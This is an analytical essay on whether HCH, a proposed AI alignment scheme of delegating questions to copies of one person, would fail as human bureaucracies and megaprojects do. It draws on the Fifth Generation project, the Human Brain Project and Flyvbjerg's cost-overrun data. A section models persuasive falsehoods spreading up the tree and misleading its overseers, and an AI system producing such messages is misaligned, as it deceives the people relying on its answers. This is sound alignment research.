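There are two reasons to think that "every" is too demanding. The first is that a problem does not have to be divisible if one worker can solve it. The largest indivisible piece only has to fit into the time a worker has. A proof that takes an hour to understand is an obstacle for people with 15 minutes but not for people with a day. Claims about whether HCH will run into indivisible problems are therefore hard to assess without a time limit.

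The other reason is that a problem can usually be broken down in more than one way, and an indivisible piece blocks only the plans that contain it. If there are five plans, each with an independent 40 percent chance of avoiding all such pieces, the chance that at least one avoids them is 1 − 0.6⁵, or about 92 percent. HCH needs to find one plan in which every sub-problem is manageable.

However, some difficulties may arise in every plan. Christiano's general relativity textbook may be an example, because somebody has to write the sentences that explain the theory no matter how the workers divide the chapters. Wentworth's argument is strongest for problems of this kind, but it is unclear how common they are.

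### Two ambitious programmes that fell short

To learn what made the celebrated projects succeed, we need to compare them with ambitious programmes that did not succeed, such as Japan's Fifth Generation project and the European Union's Human Brain Project. Both had public money, a coordinated plan and a goal that no individual could have reached. Two cases can't provide a base rate, especially as both are famous, but they do show whether the problem was a failure to divide the work.

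Japan's Ministry of International Trade and Industry launched the Fifth Generation project in 1982 to develop computers that could reason from stored knowledge. *Fifth Generation Computer System (FGCS) summary* (Kahaner, 1993), which relays accounts by people close to the project, reports that a committee spent three years and well over a hundred meetings preparing for it. The goal was a prototype with 1,000 processors that would make 100 million to a billion logical inferences per second. The project took 11 years instead of the planned ten. *A Retrospective and Prospects of the Fifth Generation Computer Project* (Ishikawa, 1993) gives the cost as 54.15 billion yen, or about 417 million dollars.

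The public expected more than fast inference. The Los Angeles Times (1989) described the original plans for a computer that would think, talk and respond to voice commands, in an effort comparable to the Moon landing. It reported that after seven years the project had gone in a very different direction from the one its founders expected.

The researchers did manage to divide their work. They started with the programming language Prolog, but found that it had no good way to run several processes at once. After studying the alternatives, a researcher, Ueda, designed a new language that did, and it became the core of the project's own language, KL1. One group could then build parallel machines to run KL1 while another wrote software in it. Koichi Furukawa, whose summary Kahaner reproduces, considered Ueda's language the most important achievement for the project's success. It gave the two groups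 an excellent interface, but the researchers did not have it when they started.

As the project was ending, Ehud Shapiro, a computer scientist whose own work had influenced its choice of language, judged that it had reached its technological goals (Shapiro 1992). Its applications showed that computers based on logic programming were practical, but not that they were better than the alternatives, and commercial use was not as far along as supporters had hoped. He thought this was partly because the researchers had little time for applications, but more because they had developed them in an artificial setting, without the people who would need them.

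Others dispute that this was a failure. Nakamura and Shibuya (1996), in *Japan's technology policy*, respond to the complaint about commercial results by saying that the main aim was always basic research for the international community. Watkins, citing a 1992 New York Times report, says the project trained hundreds and perhaps thousands of engineers in advanced computer science.

On Shapiro's account, the parts of the project mostly worked. The doubtful decision was the top-level one to base everything on logic programming. Similarly, if the first person in HCH commits to the wrong approach, thousands of copies may answer their sub-questions correctly and still leave the original question unanswered.

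The Human Brain Project had more trouble with its parts. It began in 2013, and its founder, the neuroscientist Henry Markram, said it could simulate the human brain at the level of cells within a decade. According to Scientific American's *Scientists Tried to Re-create an Entire Human Brain in a Computer* (2023), the project was supposed to get 1 billion euros and received 607 million, of which 406 million came from the EU. About 500 scientists took part, but they did not simulate a whole human brain.

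They did produce detailed maps of about 200 brain regions and identified six previously unknown regions. They also built computer models of individual patients' brains, which doctors are testing as a guide to epilepsy surgery in a trial with 356 participants. But critics and organizers agreed that the work was fragmented. Yves Frégnac, a member of the project, told the magazine, "I don't see the brain; I see bits of the brain." The project ran six technical platforms that were fairly independent at first, and it didn't make a serious effort to join their technologies together until its last three years.

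That complaint matches what critics expect from HCH: many good answers to small questions and no answer to the large one. But the project had problems that HCH would not share. In 2014 its leaders cut much of the research on cognition, and 18 laboratories left. More than 150 scientists signed a letter of protest, and the board replaced the executive committee the following year. Markram said part of the dispute was about funding. It is hard to know how fragmented the project would still have been if everyone had agreed and the full billion had arrived. David Hansel, a neuroscientist outside the project, thought it never had a list of reasonable questions.

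An expert panel that assessed the Human Brain Project for the European Commission reached a much more favourable verdict. Pipa, Chiappalone and colleagues (2024), in *Human Brain Project 10 Years Assessment*, describe the project's specific objective as building a shared digital infrastructure for brain research, which it did. They count more than 3,000 publications and report that the project exceeded nine of its 15 performance targets. Unlike Scientific American, they treat the whole 607 million euros as EU funding.

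The project failed to deliver what Markram promised but achieved the objective stated in the panel's assessment, so anyone compiling a base rate would have to choose which standard to apply. Timothy O'Leary, a neuroscientist who was not involved, doubted that it would have been funded without a "ridiculously ambitious" goal. If sponsors reward such promises, judging projects by their original goals will make organizations look worse at solving problems than they are. Using goals that managers revised along the way will have the opposite effect.

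## The case that human organizations are the wrong comparison

Some people in the debate think the record of human organizations is hardly evidence about HCH at all, whether supporters cite Apollo or sceptics point to forgotten failures. Unlike any company so far, an HCH tree consists of copies of one person, who work unpaid and can number in the billions. If these differences matter enough, the success rate of human projects would not help anyone predict how HCH would do, whether that rate was 80 percent or 8 percent.

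Most of this case comes from replies to John Wentworth, who expects HCH to fail in much the same ways and for much the same reasons as real bureaucracies.

### Workers who want the same thing

Wei Dai, a longtime writer on AI alignment, objected that Wentworth applied intuitions about human institutions to HCH without explaining why they should still hold. Real employees have different interests, even if most consciously try to help. They are also expensive, so institutions have to economize on them.

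Dai took the point about interests from economics. Economists' models of why firms exist and where markets waste value all depend on people having different interests. Suppose a monopolist makes a product for $4 and charges $10. A customer who would pay $7 goes without it, although any price between $4 and $7 would leave both better off. Economists call the lost gain deadweight loss. A seller who cared about the customer's gains as much as her own would have no reason to refuse the sale. Dai thought that most such inefficiencies would disappear from the models if everyone shared the same aims. It would then be puzzling that people form large hierarchical firms instead of trading services as independent contractors.

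Wentworth had read some of the same research and drew a different lesson. He thinks a major difficulty is credit assignment, or working out whose work contributed to a result. If a new product sells badly, the cause may be the design or the advertising. Dishonest managers will blame each other, but even honest managers may not know which it was. Dai replied that everybody in real institutions has an incentive to claim too much credit, so we can't learn from those institutions how hard credit assignment would be without that incentive.

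Wentworth replied that most of the start-ups where he had worked had about 20 people who generally seemed to share an aim and did not try to manipulate who got credit, yet they still had plenty of coordination problems. This is useful evidence because it largely removes conflicting motives from the comparison. However, it is one person's recollection of a few firms, and colleagues who agree on a goal may still understand one another less well than copies would. That advantage may be modest, though. Rohin Shah, who is more hopeful about HCH than Wentworth, has written that it would be hard to explain something to a copy of himself who didn't already know the answer.

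Another participant described a household whose members trusted one another completely. Early in the Covid pandemic, they often spent hours each week negotiating rules about takeaway food and walks with friends. They then replaced the rules with a charge: each person added up the risk from their own activities in microcovids, where one microcovid is a one-in-a-million chance of catching the disease, and paid the house a dollar for each. Nobody had been cheating before, but the charge still greatly reduced the negotiating because it gave the housemates a quick way to compare one person's walk with another person's dinner.

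Dai accepted that prices carry information even among people who agree. But people with conflicting aims also distort the prices they quote, so some deals that would benefit both sides fall through. Finding out what an action costs somebody else only takes labour, which may not matter much if labour is free. Dai was fairly sceptical about HCH overall, but objected that Wentworth had not explained why shared aims and unlimited free labour would still not be enough.

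It is also uncertain how far the copies would share an aim. Joe Collman, another alignment researcher, specified that they would share all their *unselfish* values. Their selfish values could conflict, since two copies of a woman who wants a promotion would each want it for herself. Wentworth added that imitations of people would inherit human tendencies to hide evidence against their own answers, avoid tests that might refute them, and blame mistakes on a sub-question elsewhere in the tree.

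Shah imagines each worker as an AI system with roughly human skill at the task but without most other human wants. He thinks producing such a system is the hard part. Even if the workers had ordinary human desires, he would expect less office politics among identical copies.

### Training once and hiring without limit

Shah's next argument is about protocols, the agreed procedures workers use to divide questions and report answers. Suppose a good protocol takes 40 hours to learn. A company with 1,000 employees needs 40,000 hours to train them all. Someone who trains one person and then copies her needs only 40 hours, however many copies there are, and could use the other 39,960 to improve the protocol.

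Wentworth accepted this point. He added that if HCH needs better protocols to outperform existing institutions, proposals should make those protocols much more central, and testing them on people now should be a high priority for researchers.

A protocol can teach a worker in advance how to phrase a sub-question or when to ask for a second opinion, but she can't learn about a specific problem until she receives it. Steven Byrnes's engineers relied on knowledge of the problem they were working on, and each copy would have to acquire such knowledge within her own time limit.

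Shah also pointed to the size of the tree. After 100 rounds of training in which each worker can ask two sub-questions, the model approximates a bureaucracy of 2¹⁰⁰ workers, or about 1.3 × 10³⁰, which is more than 10²⁰ times the number of people now alive. He conceded that the approximation would probably be rather bad, but thought that an organization of this size might use strategies that no human bureaucracy can.

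Wentworth was unconvinced, because the problems of bureaucracies seem to get worse as they grow. Any scheme can be defended by supposing that it would work better at a size nobody has seen. Shah agreed that size favours HCH only if larger trees do at least slightly better than smaller ones, and he hoped they would mainly because of the other differences. He could easily imagine a team of copies of himself doing much better than one, provided they had time to get used to a protocol and adapt it. He found a giant number of copies harder to imagine, though he thought it would probably go fine.

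Free labour may matter more than size. Dai asked whether coordination would still be scarce if an organization could cheaply add more coordinators. Wentworth replied that if extra coordinators kept helping, institutions would spend more of their budgets on them than on anything else, and most do not. He acknowledged two weaknesses in this reply. Managers may hire too few coordinators because they don't want rivals for influence, and particularly good coordinators are extremely expensive.

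The comparison is also weak because companies pay salaries and HCH does not. A company's budget shows at most where extra coordination stops being worth the money, and more coordination might keep helping well past that point.

Shah's last difference is that governments and the public impose rules on large organizations that small teams can often ignore. HCH might escape these rules, but its designers could impose similar ones, such as requiring every worker to keep her reasoning transparent. Shah thought people who gave an AI system feedback on its reasoning would at least pay more attention to what they were doing than the outsiders who impose bad rules on bureaucracies. He was less sure whether requiring transparency would itself be a bad rule.

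### Spending nearly all the effort on checking

Collman thought Wentworth had mostly shown that HCH is inefficient, which is not a strong objection because nobody designed HCH to be efficient. HCH could spend over 99 percent of its effort on checking. It could also come to resemble science, with many teams trying different approaches, criticizing one another and failing more often than they succeed.

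The person at the top would not have to rely entirely on her own first division of the question, because she could pass the question on unchanged to a scientific community of copies of herself. Some teams would work on the question, others would summarize and criticize their results, and others would decide which approaches deserved more effort. The "person" could also be a hand-picked group of experts with carefully chosen tools.

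Wentworth replied that HCH will do this checking only if the person in it decides to, and that she must then work out how to make it useful. He also insisted that he was describing a limit on what HCH can do at all, since someone who can't recognize expertise can't delegate the task of recognizing it.

Suppose that 101 reviewers vote on which of two answers is better, and that each independently has a 60 percent chance of recognizing the better one. The majority will choose correctly about 98 percent of the time. But if the worse answer is so fluent that each reviewer has only a 40 percent chance of recognizing the better one, the majority will choose correctly about 2 percent of the time, and adding reviewers would lower that further. Copies of one person would not judge independently, so voting would have a weaker effect, but it would still help in the first case and hurt in the second.

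A tree could sometimes avoid this by asking easier questions, such as whether an expert's earlier predictions came true. But somebody has to think of those questions, and Wentworth complained that defences of HCH usually take this for granted. Whenever a critic raises a problem, a defender replies that the people in the tree can do something about it. After enough of these replies, HCH depends on a long unwritten list of things that people must remember to do. Wentworth wanted to see the list before anyone relied on HCH. He doubted that HCH could write it, because the copies writing it would first have to know what to ask.

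Collman answered that of course there was such a list, and that was why the system included a human. If designers could specify everything she had to do, they probably wouldn't need her. He was fairly confident that a team of his choice, given a couple of weeks and access to its own HCH, would find an adequate answer to each problem raised so far. He doubted that anyone could be much more certain about a scheme that relies on people.

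Collman was not sure that HCH could solve every kind of problem, but he saw no strong reason to expect it to give a wrong answer rather than admit that a problem was too hard, perhaps with some useful suggestions. Such an admission would be far safer than a confident mistake, though it would leave the question unanswered. He also thought the argument from bureaucracy was more convincing against trained systems, for which such elaborate arrangements are impractical. And he expected HCH to suit some tasks badly, especially long reflection about values, during which the thinkers would probably have to change.

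### Messages that spread because they persuade

Honest workers with a shared aim could still pass on falsehoods. Wentworth imagined a worker far down the tree who ignores her sub-question and instead replies that the person at the top urgently needs to know something, with an argument attached. If the argument convinces the worker above her, that worker includes it in her own answer. How far up the message travels depends on how persuasive it is, whether or not it is true. In an enormous tree, workers will pass up many such messages, and the one that gets furthest may be extraordinarily persuasive even though nobody meant to deceive.

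A simple model gives a sense of how well workers would have to filter. Suppose that each worker asks two sub-questions, and that one in a million workers at the bottom produces a persuasive falsehood. Every worker above, including the one at the top, passes it on with probability 0.9. If there are *d* levels below the top, the expected number of these messages in the final answer is

10⁻⁶ × (2 × 0.9)^*d*.

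The expected number is about 0.13 for 20 levels and about 46 for 30 levels. If workers passed on only 40 percent of the messages they received, the number in brackets would be 0.8, and the expected number would shrink as the tree grew deeper. For it to shrink, workers who ask two sub-questions have to stop more than half of these messages at every level, and workers who ask ten have to stop more than 90 percent.

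If they discarded every answer that does not address the question, they would lose true warnings along with false ones. At Los Alamos, for example, a worker asked only how often plutonium atoms split would have had to volunteer that the main bomb design would fail.

Neither side was certain how much damage this process would do. Shah thought it could become a major problem for HCH, but knew of no good real-world evidence that it alone makes teams not worthwhile. Wentworth expected copies of himself to watch for it, especially if they could form something like a society of small teams instead of a bureaucracy, but he was much more pessimistic about most other people. He would also be a lot more optimistic if the workers could run experiments, because experiments can refute even a persuasive false claim.

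### The reference class problem

Anyone who wants to apply a base rate to HCH first has to decide what kind of thing it is. Several answers are defensible.

| Possible class | What HCH has in common with it | How HCH differs |
|---|---|---|
| Large organizations | Many workers, each with part of a job | The workers are copies and cost nothing to add |
| Small teams with a common goal | Little conflict over aims | Far more workers, with far less time each |
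| Scientific communities | Parallel attempts and mutual criticism | One person's range of ideas, and perhaps no experiments |
| Untried schemes that look good on paper | No record of success or failure | The other members may have nothing else in common with it |

We have no reason to expect these classes to have similar success rates. A single case belongs to many classes, which give it different probabilities. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* (Roth and Tolbert, 2025) discusses a standard example in which a rodeo has 1,000 spectators and only ten paid. Of the ten spectators who are former Boy Scouts, nine paid, and of the three who are Canadian, two paid. Alfred is the only spectator who is both. The chance that he got in without paying is 99 percent if we class him with the spectators, 10 percent with the Scouts, and 33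 percent with the Canadians.

In this case the numbers happen to give the answer. Nine Scouts and two Canadians make eleven, but only ten people paid, so one of them must be both a Scout and a Canadian. Alfred must therefore have paid. Someone who only argued about which of the three classes was right would miss this. Similarly, examining how HCH's features interact may be more useful than choosing a single class for it.

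Defining probability differently does not remove the difficulty. It is usually regarded as a problem for people who define probability as a frequency, but Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* (2007) that versions of the other main interpretations, including the view that probabilities are degrees of belief, have their own forms of it. *A Unifying Perspective on Probabilities as Model Predictions* (2026) denies that it is really a problem. If a probability is a prediction made with a model, it is unsurprising that two mortality tables give the same person different chances of dying. But a developer deciding whether to rely on HCH would still need to choose between different models' predictions.

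Forecasters often choose comparison cases well enough in practice. *Delusion and Deception in Large Infrastructure Projects* (2013) describes reference class forecasting, in which a planner sets aside a project's details and starts from the results of similar projects. In 2004 the promoters of a tram line in Edinburgh estimated that it would cost £255 million, or about £319 million with a 25 percent allowance. Reviewers used statistical tests to check that 46 earlier rail projects were comparable, then compared the tram line with them. They concluded that £357 million was more realistic, and that even this left a 50 percent risk of going over budget.

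Planners can also use the method to decide how far to trust their own judgment. Suppose a planner expects a railway to cost 4 billion dollars, but similar railways cost 7 billion on average. If the correlation between such forecasts and actual costs is 0.6, the corrected forecast is 7 + 0.6 × (4 − 7) = 5.2 billion. The less reliable such forecasts are, the closer the corrected forecast is to the average for similar railways.

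For HCH, both inputs are missing. Suppose a supporter expects it to answer 80 percent of hard questions. If the correlation between predictions and results is 0.6, the corrected figure is 56 percent with a class average of 20 percent, and 72 percent with a class average of 60 percent. Nobody knows which average to use, and the 0.6 would also be a guess, because nobody has a record of predicting how well such trees perform.

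*Delusion and Deception* recommends a reference class broad enough for meaningful statistics but narrow enough to be truly comparable, and warns that such a class is harder to find for projects with new technology. *Distributional Reference Class Forecasting of Corporate Sales Growth With Multiple Reference Variables* (2024) adds that a class of extremely similar cases may be too small to be informative and may bias the forecast. This trade-off is especially severe for HCH because a perfectly comparable class, made up of trees of identical workers, would have no members.

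Daniel Kokotajlo, who writes forecasts about AI, criticized people who ignore these limits in *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021). The "outside view" originally meant something close to reference class forecasting, but Kokotajlo had noticed people using the term for many other things, including extrapolating a trend, deferring to experts and distrusting ideas that sound weird. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved reference classes, and thought the term gave the rest a scientific respectability they didn't deserve. He had also heard someone argue that forecasts of AI rapidly overtaking human abilities must rely on the outside view because nobody has ever seen it happen. He thought this was backwards, since the method works best when there are many past cases.

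Kokotajlo recommended dropping the term and naming the method used instead. One reviewer thought the term was too helpful to drop and that asking people to be specific would be enough. Kokotajlo called this milder advice sensible but stood by his own.

By Kokotajlo's standards, the argument from organizations to HCH is an analogy, which allows a smaller sample and looser similarities than a reference class does. Eliezer Yudkowsky suggested that a comparison is only an analogy if the new case differs from the members of the class more than they differ from one another. A space programme and a software company are very different, but both employ distinct people who stay for months and learn on the job. HCH differs from both in these respects, so by Yudkowsky's test the comparison is only an analogy.

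Analogies can still be informative, and people who reject them too quickly have a poor record. Bent Flyvbjerg, who studies large projects, uses the term "uniqueness bias" for planners' tendency to see their project as more unusual than it is. A project may be the first of its kind in one town, for example, but resemble hundreds elsewhere. *Top Ten Behavioral Biases in Project Management* (2022) cites research on IT projects in which managers who saw their projects as unique performed significantly worse than others.

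Wentworth was similarly suspicious of his own optimism. He thought that most people expect a bureaucracy of copies of themselves to work better than existing bureaucracies, and that most of them are wrong. The differences Dai and Shah list between HCH and human organizations are much larger than the differences between IT projects, but a large difference helps HCH only if it removes something that makes organizations fail.

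The problem becomes easier when there are many predictions to check. Roth and Tolbert consider two models that both seem to fit the evidence but disagree about many individuals. Suppose one model gives each of 1,000 patients a 20 percent chance of returning to hospital, and the other gives each a 60 percent chance. If 550 return, the first model is clearly wrong about this group. Similarly, researchers could have small trees answer hundreds of questions and see whose predictions did better, but they can't do this with one forecast about a vast tree that nobody can build.

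### Four questions that divide the three views

People who argue from successes, people who argue from selection and people who reject the comparison disagree mainly about four questions.

1. **How often do large projects fail?** A low failure rate in a sample that includes the forgotten projects would weaken the argument from selection, and a high one would weaken the argument from successes. Dai's objection would survive either result, because it concerns whether the rate applies to HCH at all.

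2. **Do they fail because of conflicting motives or because their parts depend on one another?** Planners who deliberately underestimate costs to win approval have a motive that copies with a shared aim might lack. But if projects fail because a change to one component forces changes to many others, or because good interfaces are scarce, the copies would face the same difficulty. This question matters most for deciding how much of the record carries over.

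3. **Which problems are exceptions?** Wentworth accepts that production lines and competitive markets divide some work well. If the problems that organizations solve reliably have something in common, we can ask whether a question for HCH has it too. Supporters need such problems to include nearly everything they would want to ask, unless a tree can find a way around the rest.

4. **What happens when researchers test divided work directly?** An experiment can give cooperative workers a few minutes each and a protocol they have practised, which removes several of the differences between organizations and HCH. A good result would support Shah's hopes for protocols. A bad one would be hard to blame on office politics, though a defender could still say that the workers had too little time or that the tree was too small.

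## How often megaprojects miss their cost, time and benefit targets

Most claims that large projects usually go wrong rely on records that Bent Flyvbjerg and his colleagues have been collecting for more than two decades. Their best-known result is that only about one project in 200 meets its targets for cost, time and benefits. The other 199 include many finished projects that people still use, so this figure is not the base rate that the argument about HCH lacks.

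### Where the figures come from

In *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (2002), Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl compared estimated and actual construction costs, adjusted for inflation, for 258 road, rail, bridge and tunnel projects completed in 20 countries between 1927 and 1998. They used the estimates available when the authorities decided to build. Actual costs exceeded the estimate in 86 percent of projects. The average overrun for the whole sample was 28 percent, and estimates had not improved over 70 years.

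The researchers considered every project they knew of with usable cost data. They found 343 and rejected 85, of which 27 had doubtful figures, 12 were too old for reliable price indices, and 46 had overruns calculated before construction ended. The last exclusion is sensible in a study of final costs, but it means the remaining sample of 258 can't include abandoned projects. Most of the 258 were also too small to be megaprojects. The average cost across the sample was about 349 million dollars, and the smallest projects, mostly stretches of road, cost as little as 1.5 million.

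Flyvbjerg (2014), in *What You Should Know About Megaprojects, and Why*, extended the claim to megaprojects of every kind and called it an iron law: "Over budget, over time, over and over again". He defined success as meeting the cost, schedule and benefit targets, and calculated, rather than counted, that about one project in a thousand succeeds. If one project in ten meets each target, then 1/10 × 1/10 × 1/10 = 1/1,000. Flyvbjerg added that if two in ten met each target, the rate would still be only eight in a thousand. But multiplying the rates assumes that the three results are independent. If the same well-run tenth of projects met all three targets, the success rate would be one in ten.

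*How large are megaprojects*, an undated page from Saïd Business School, the Oxford school where Flyvbjerg worked, gives an actual count. Of 3,022 projects, 27 percent were on budget or better, 2.8 percent met both their budget and their schedule, and 0.2 percent met both and delivered the expected benefits. The school does not explain how the researchers chose these projects or which estimates they used as a baseline. Since 0.2 percent of 3,022 is about six projects, two more successes would have raised the success rate by about a third.

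Flyvbjerg and the journalist Dan Gardner used a larger database for their 2023 book *How Big Things Get Done*. According to strategy+business' *Why do large projects go over budget?*, it contains more than 16,000 projects from over 20 fields and 136 countries, going back to 1910. Only 8.5 percent met their targets for both cost and time. Flyvbjerg and Gardner's summary for the Next Big Idea Club reports that nearly 48 percent were on budget and 0.5 percent met their cost, time and benefit targets. According to *Five Things You Should Know about Cost Overrun* (Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues, 2018), the group had so far included every project with reliable data, whether from its own research or other people's, and kept the decision to build as the baseline.

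The newest figures, from July 2026, cover more than 22,000 projects. Alexander Budzier, who has often written with Flyvbjerg, reports them in the Project Management Institute's *What 22,000 Projects Reveal About Success and Failure* (2026).

| Projects | On budget | Also on time | Also delivered the benefits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 258 (transport only, 2002) | 14% | not studied | not studied |
| 3,022 (undated) | 27% | 2.8% | 0.2% |
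| Over 16,000 (2023) | 48% | 8.5% | 0.5% |
| Over 22,000 (2026) | 50% | 8% | 0.5% |

The share of projects on budget rises from 14 percent in the first row of the table to 50 percent in the last. The samples contain different mixes of projects, so this does not show that planners have improved. But only half of the projects in the largest sample went over budget, a much weaker pattern than the iron law suggests.

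The last column may also represent fewer projects than it seems to. Half a percent of 16,000 is 80, but researchers can judge benefits only for projects with a record of them. *Infrastructure projects history of understated costs and overstated benefits* (Conversable Economist, 2021) describes a study in which Flyvbjerg and Dirk Bester had both cost and benefit data for 2,062 projects. Half a percent of a group that size would be about ten.

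### Why so few projects meet all three targets

Even excellent planners would fail this test most of the time. If their estimates are unbiased, so that each is as likely to be too high as too low, a project has a 50 percent chance of meeting each target. If the results are also independent, it has a 12.5 percent (0.5³) chance of meeting all three, and seven out of eight projects would count as failures.

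The real figure of 0.5 percent is 25 times lower, so bad luck with unbiased estimates can't explain it. Most of the drop comes after the first target. In the database of 16,000 projects, about 18 percent of those on budget were also on time, and only about 6 percent of the projects that met both targets also delivered the promised benefits. The 0.5 percent figure therefore depends heavily on how researchers measured benefits, which are harder to measure than costs.

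The test also doesn't measure the size of a miss, so a bridge that opens a month late fails along with one that never opens. Only a minority of projects have extreme overruns. In a sample of 11,011 projects, *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives* (2026) reports overruns above 50 percent for 8.3 percent of projects built from repeated units and 18.7 percent of the rest.

Apollo would also fail, because it cost about 25 percent more than NASA's early estimate. The James Webb Space Telescope went 450 percent over budget, according to strategy+business, but astronomers now use it to study some of the earliest galaxies. Someone who used this database to give HCH a 0.5 percent chance of solving a hard problem would be counting the Moon landing and the telescope as evidence that organizations can't solve hard problems.

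### The dispute over the data

Flyvbjerg's research has influenced how governments budget. *Academics clash over causes of transport project cost rises* (Forster, 2018) reported that the British Treasury required sponsors of public projects to adjust their estimates for optimism. *Debunking ‘fake news’ in a post-truth era* (Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui, 2018) attacked the 2002 study that started this line of work, questioning both its methods and its explanation of why costs rise.

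Part of the disagreement is about which baseline to measure overruns from. Suppose a government approves a road at 100 million dollars, signs contracts worth 120 million and finally pays 126 million. The overrun is 26 percent measured from the decision to build, but 5 percent measured from the contracts. Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui preferred the contract price and thought the earlier baseline inflated the figures. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that the contract price is right for judging contractors, but that they wanted to know whether politicians had accurate information when they approved the project.

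The earlier baseline is also more relevant to HCH, because the person at the top of the tree has to divide the question before anyone has worked on the parts. By the time a government signs contracts, engineers have already discovered many of the parts that the first plan left out.

Love and Ahiaga-Dagbui also objected that the 258 projects were not a representative sample, and calculated that the study should have included 383. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that in 2002 they had already described the sample as probably unrepresentative. They also pointed out that once a population is large, its size hardly affects how many people a survey needs, so an opinion poll in Iceland needs as many people as one in the United States.

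They were right about the sample size, but neither a larger sample nor statistical significance removes selection bias. Flyvbjerg and colleagues argue that the selection bias in their data makes projects look better than they are, because well-run projects keep better records and managers of bad ones may hide theirs. This is plausible, and overruns were higher in a set of Swedish road projects that they thought were free of this bias, though one set of roads is weak evidence about the whole database.

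The critics' own evidence was weaker. They cited a study by the Grattan Institute, an Australian think tank, which found that most Australian transport projects came in close to their announced costs. Flyvbjerg and colleagues replied that the institute had assumed no early overrun for the 68 percent of projects with no early cost data, and had removed 56 of the worst results from a set of 542. Among 51 projects whose data the institute collected by hand, 65 percent went over budget, and the average overrun across all 51 was 52 percent. Love had also published a study in which 55 of 58 Australian projects exceeded even the contract price.

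More seriously, outsiders can't check most of Flyvbjerg's data because, his group says, sources often insist on confidentiality. Paul Chapman, who works at the same Oxford school, tried to avoid this problem by using public records of every project of a given kind. His *Project delivery performance* (2024) covers all 138 major road schemes that England's highways agency completed between 2001 and 2016. The median overrun was 2.4 percent, 42 percent of schemes were on or under budget, and the savings on some outweighed the overruns on others. Of the 131 schemes with data on benefits, 93 percent had benefits at least equal to their cost.

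Chapman found similar results in Sweden in *Revisiting Project Delivery Performance*, which examined 228 road projects and 96 rail projects. The median road project cost 2.7 percent more than planned, and the median rail project cost 1.8 percent less. Officials judged that 93 percent of the road projects and 70 percent of the rail projects had achieved their intended benefits.

Some of the contrast with Flyvbjerg comes from the choice of median or mean. If nine projects finish exactly on budget and one costs three times its estimate, the median overrun is zero and the mean is 20 percent. The mean is higher because it gives more weight to rare disasters than the median, which describes a typical project. Chapman cites a study of 620 Norwegian road projects with a mean overrun of about 7.9 percent and a median of about 2 percent.

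Most of Chapman's projects were much smaller than megaprojects, and experienced agencies built them in two countries with little corruption. He acknowledges that his results may not generalize. Results from less favourable samples may not generalize either. The Victorian Government's *International Major Infrastructure Projects Benchmarking Review* (2023) warns readers not to extrapolate its overrun figures beyond the projects it sampled. Still, Chapman's studies show that projects can meet their targets even when the work is divided among many people. They also support his complaint that researchers often presume projects will fail.

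But the gap in benefits is too large for differences in project size to explain easily. Swedish officials recorded 93 percent of roads as successful on benefits, while only about 6 percent of the projects in Flyvbjerg's database that met their cost and time targets also delivered their benefits. The two groups are probably measuring different things. Ika and Pinto (2022), in *The “re-meaning” of project success*, argue that researchers and managers may have only a vague idea of what success means, and that different groups rarely judge a project the same way.

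By 2026 the two sides were closer to agreement on this point. When Budzier presented the figures for 22,000 projects, he said that a project can meet its management targets and still be a complete business failure, or the reverse. He advised managers to unlearn the idea that finishing on time and on budget means everything is fine.

### Missing an estimate and being unable to do the job

The Sydney Opera House is the standard example of a successful building that badly missed its cost and time targets. It was estimated at 7 million Australian dollars and cost 102 million, an overrun of roughly 1,400 percent. It opened in 1973, ten years late. The dispute over the building drove out its architect, Jørn Utzon, who never built another work of comparable fame. The opera house is now among the best-known buildings in the world and in constant use, though according to strategy+business it is not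 well suited to opera.

According to Flyvbjerg, Joe Cahill, the premier of New South Wales, deceived parliament about the opera house's cost to get the project approved. If Cahill had announced an estimate of 50 million dollars and the same builders had still spent 102 million, the overrun would have been 104 percent. With an estimate of 100 million, it would have been 2 percent. An overrun therefore depends on the estimate as well as on the organization's performance, and much of this one reflects an estimate that was never realistic.

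However, some of the trouble came from how the organization divided the work. The government wanted an early start, so construction of the base began in 1959, before engineers had worked out how to build the roof. Workers later had to rebuild columns in the base that were too weak to support the roof. Budgeting honestly would not have prevented this. A person in HCH could cause the same problem by writing a sub-question about the base before anyone has answered the one about the roof.

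The Channel Tunnel between Britain and France failed in a different way. The engineers built a tunnel that carries trains quickly and reliably, but the planners were wrong about whether it was worth the price. Construction cost 80 percent more than planned, revenues were half the forecast, and Flyvbjerg cites an evaluation which concluded that the British economy would have been better off without the tunnel.

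HCH has unlimited labour, so a solution that takes fifteen times the expected effort still counts as a solution. Evidence about overruns therefore has little bearing on the sceptics' main worry, which is that HCH will reach a sub-problem nobody can solve or divide.

In 1967 the economist Albert Hirschman argued that planners underestimate both the difficulties of a large project and their own creativity. He thought they start because they don't foresee the difficulties, and then find solutions they could not have imagined beforehand. He called this the Hiding Hand. If he was right, an unexpected sub-problem would often be less of a threat to HCH than it looks in advance.

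Flyvbjerg objects that Hirschman looked at only 11 projects and admitted to a colleague that he had deliberately emphasized unexpected successes. An earlier study that inspired him had openly left out failures, which is a clear case of survivorship bias.

Lavagnon Ika later tested the idea on 161 projects, and the result favoured Hirschman. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues (2019) replied in *On de-bunking “Fake News” in the post-truth era* that Ika had relied on project supervisors' ratings from 1 to 7 and counted 4 or more as success, so supervisors who answered at random would have reported success 57 percent of the time. That is a good objection, but Flyvbjerg's preferred test, which compares costs and benefits with their forecasts, is also limited here, because creative engineers may rescue a project that still goes over budget.

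### Projects that never worked

The most relevant figure for HCH would be the share of projects that organizations abandoned because they could not solve the central problem. Flyvbjerg's headline figures don't distinguish these projects from those that were merely late or expensive. His 2002 sample and Chapman's English study include only completed projects, so neither can provide this share.

This omission matters much more for some purposes than for others. Suppose builders start 100 projects, abandon 20 and finish 80, 11 of them on budget. A study of finished projects would report that 14 percent were on budget, close to the true figure of 11 percent. But if all 80 work, the same study would suggest that projects always work, when a fifth of those started never did.

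Data on abandoned projects would still need careful interpretation. American power companies ordered about 250 nuclear reactors in the second half of the twentieth century and cancelled more than 100 of them, even though engineers already knew how to build reactors. Demand for electricity had grown more slowly than the companies expected, and construction had become more expensive.

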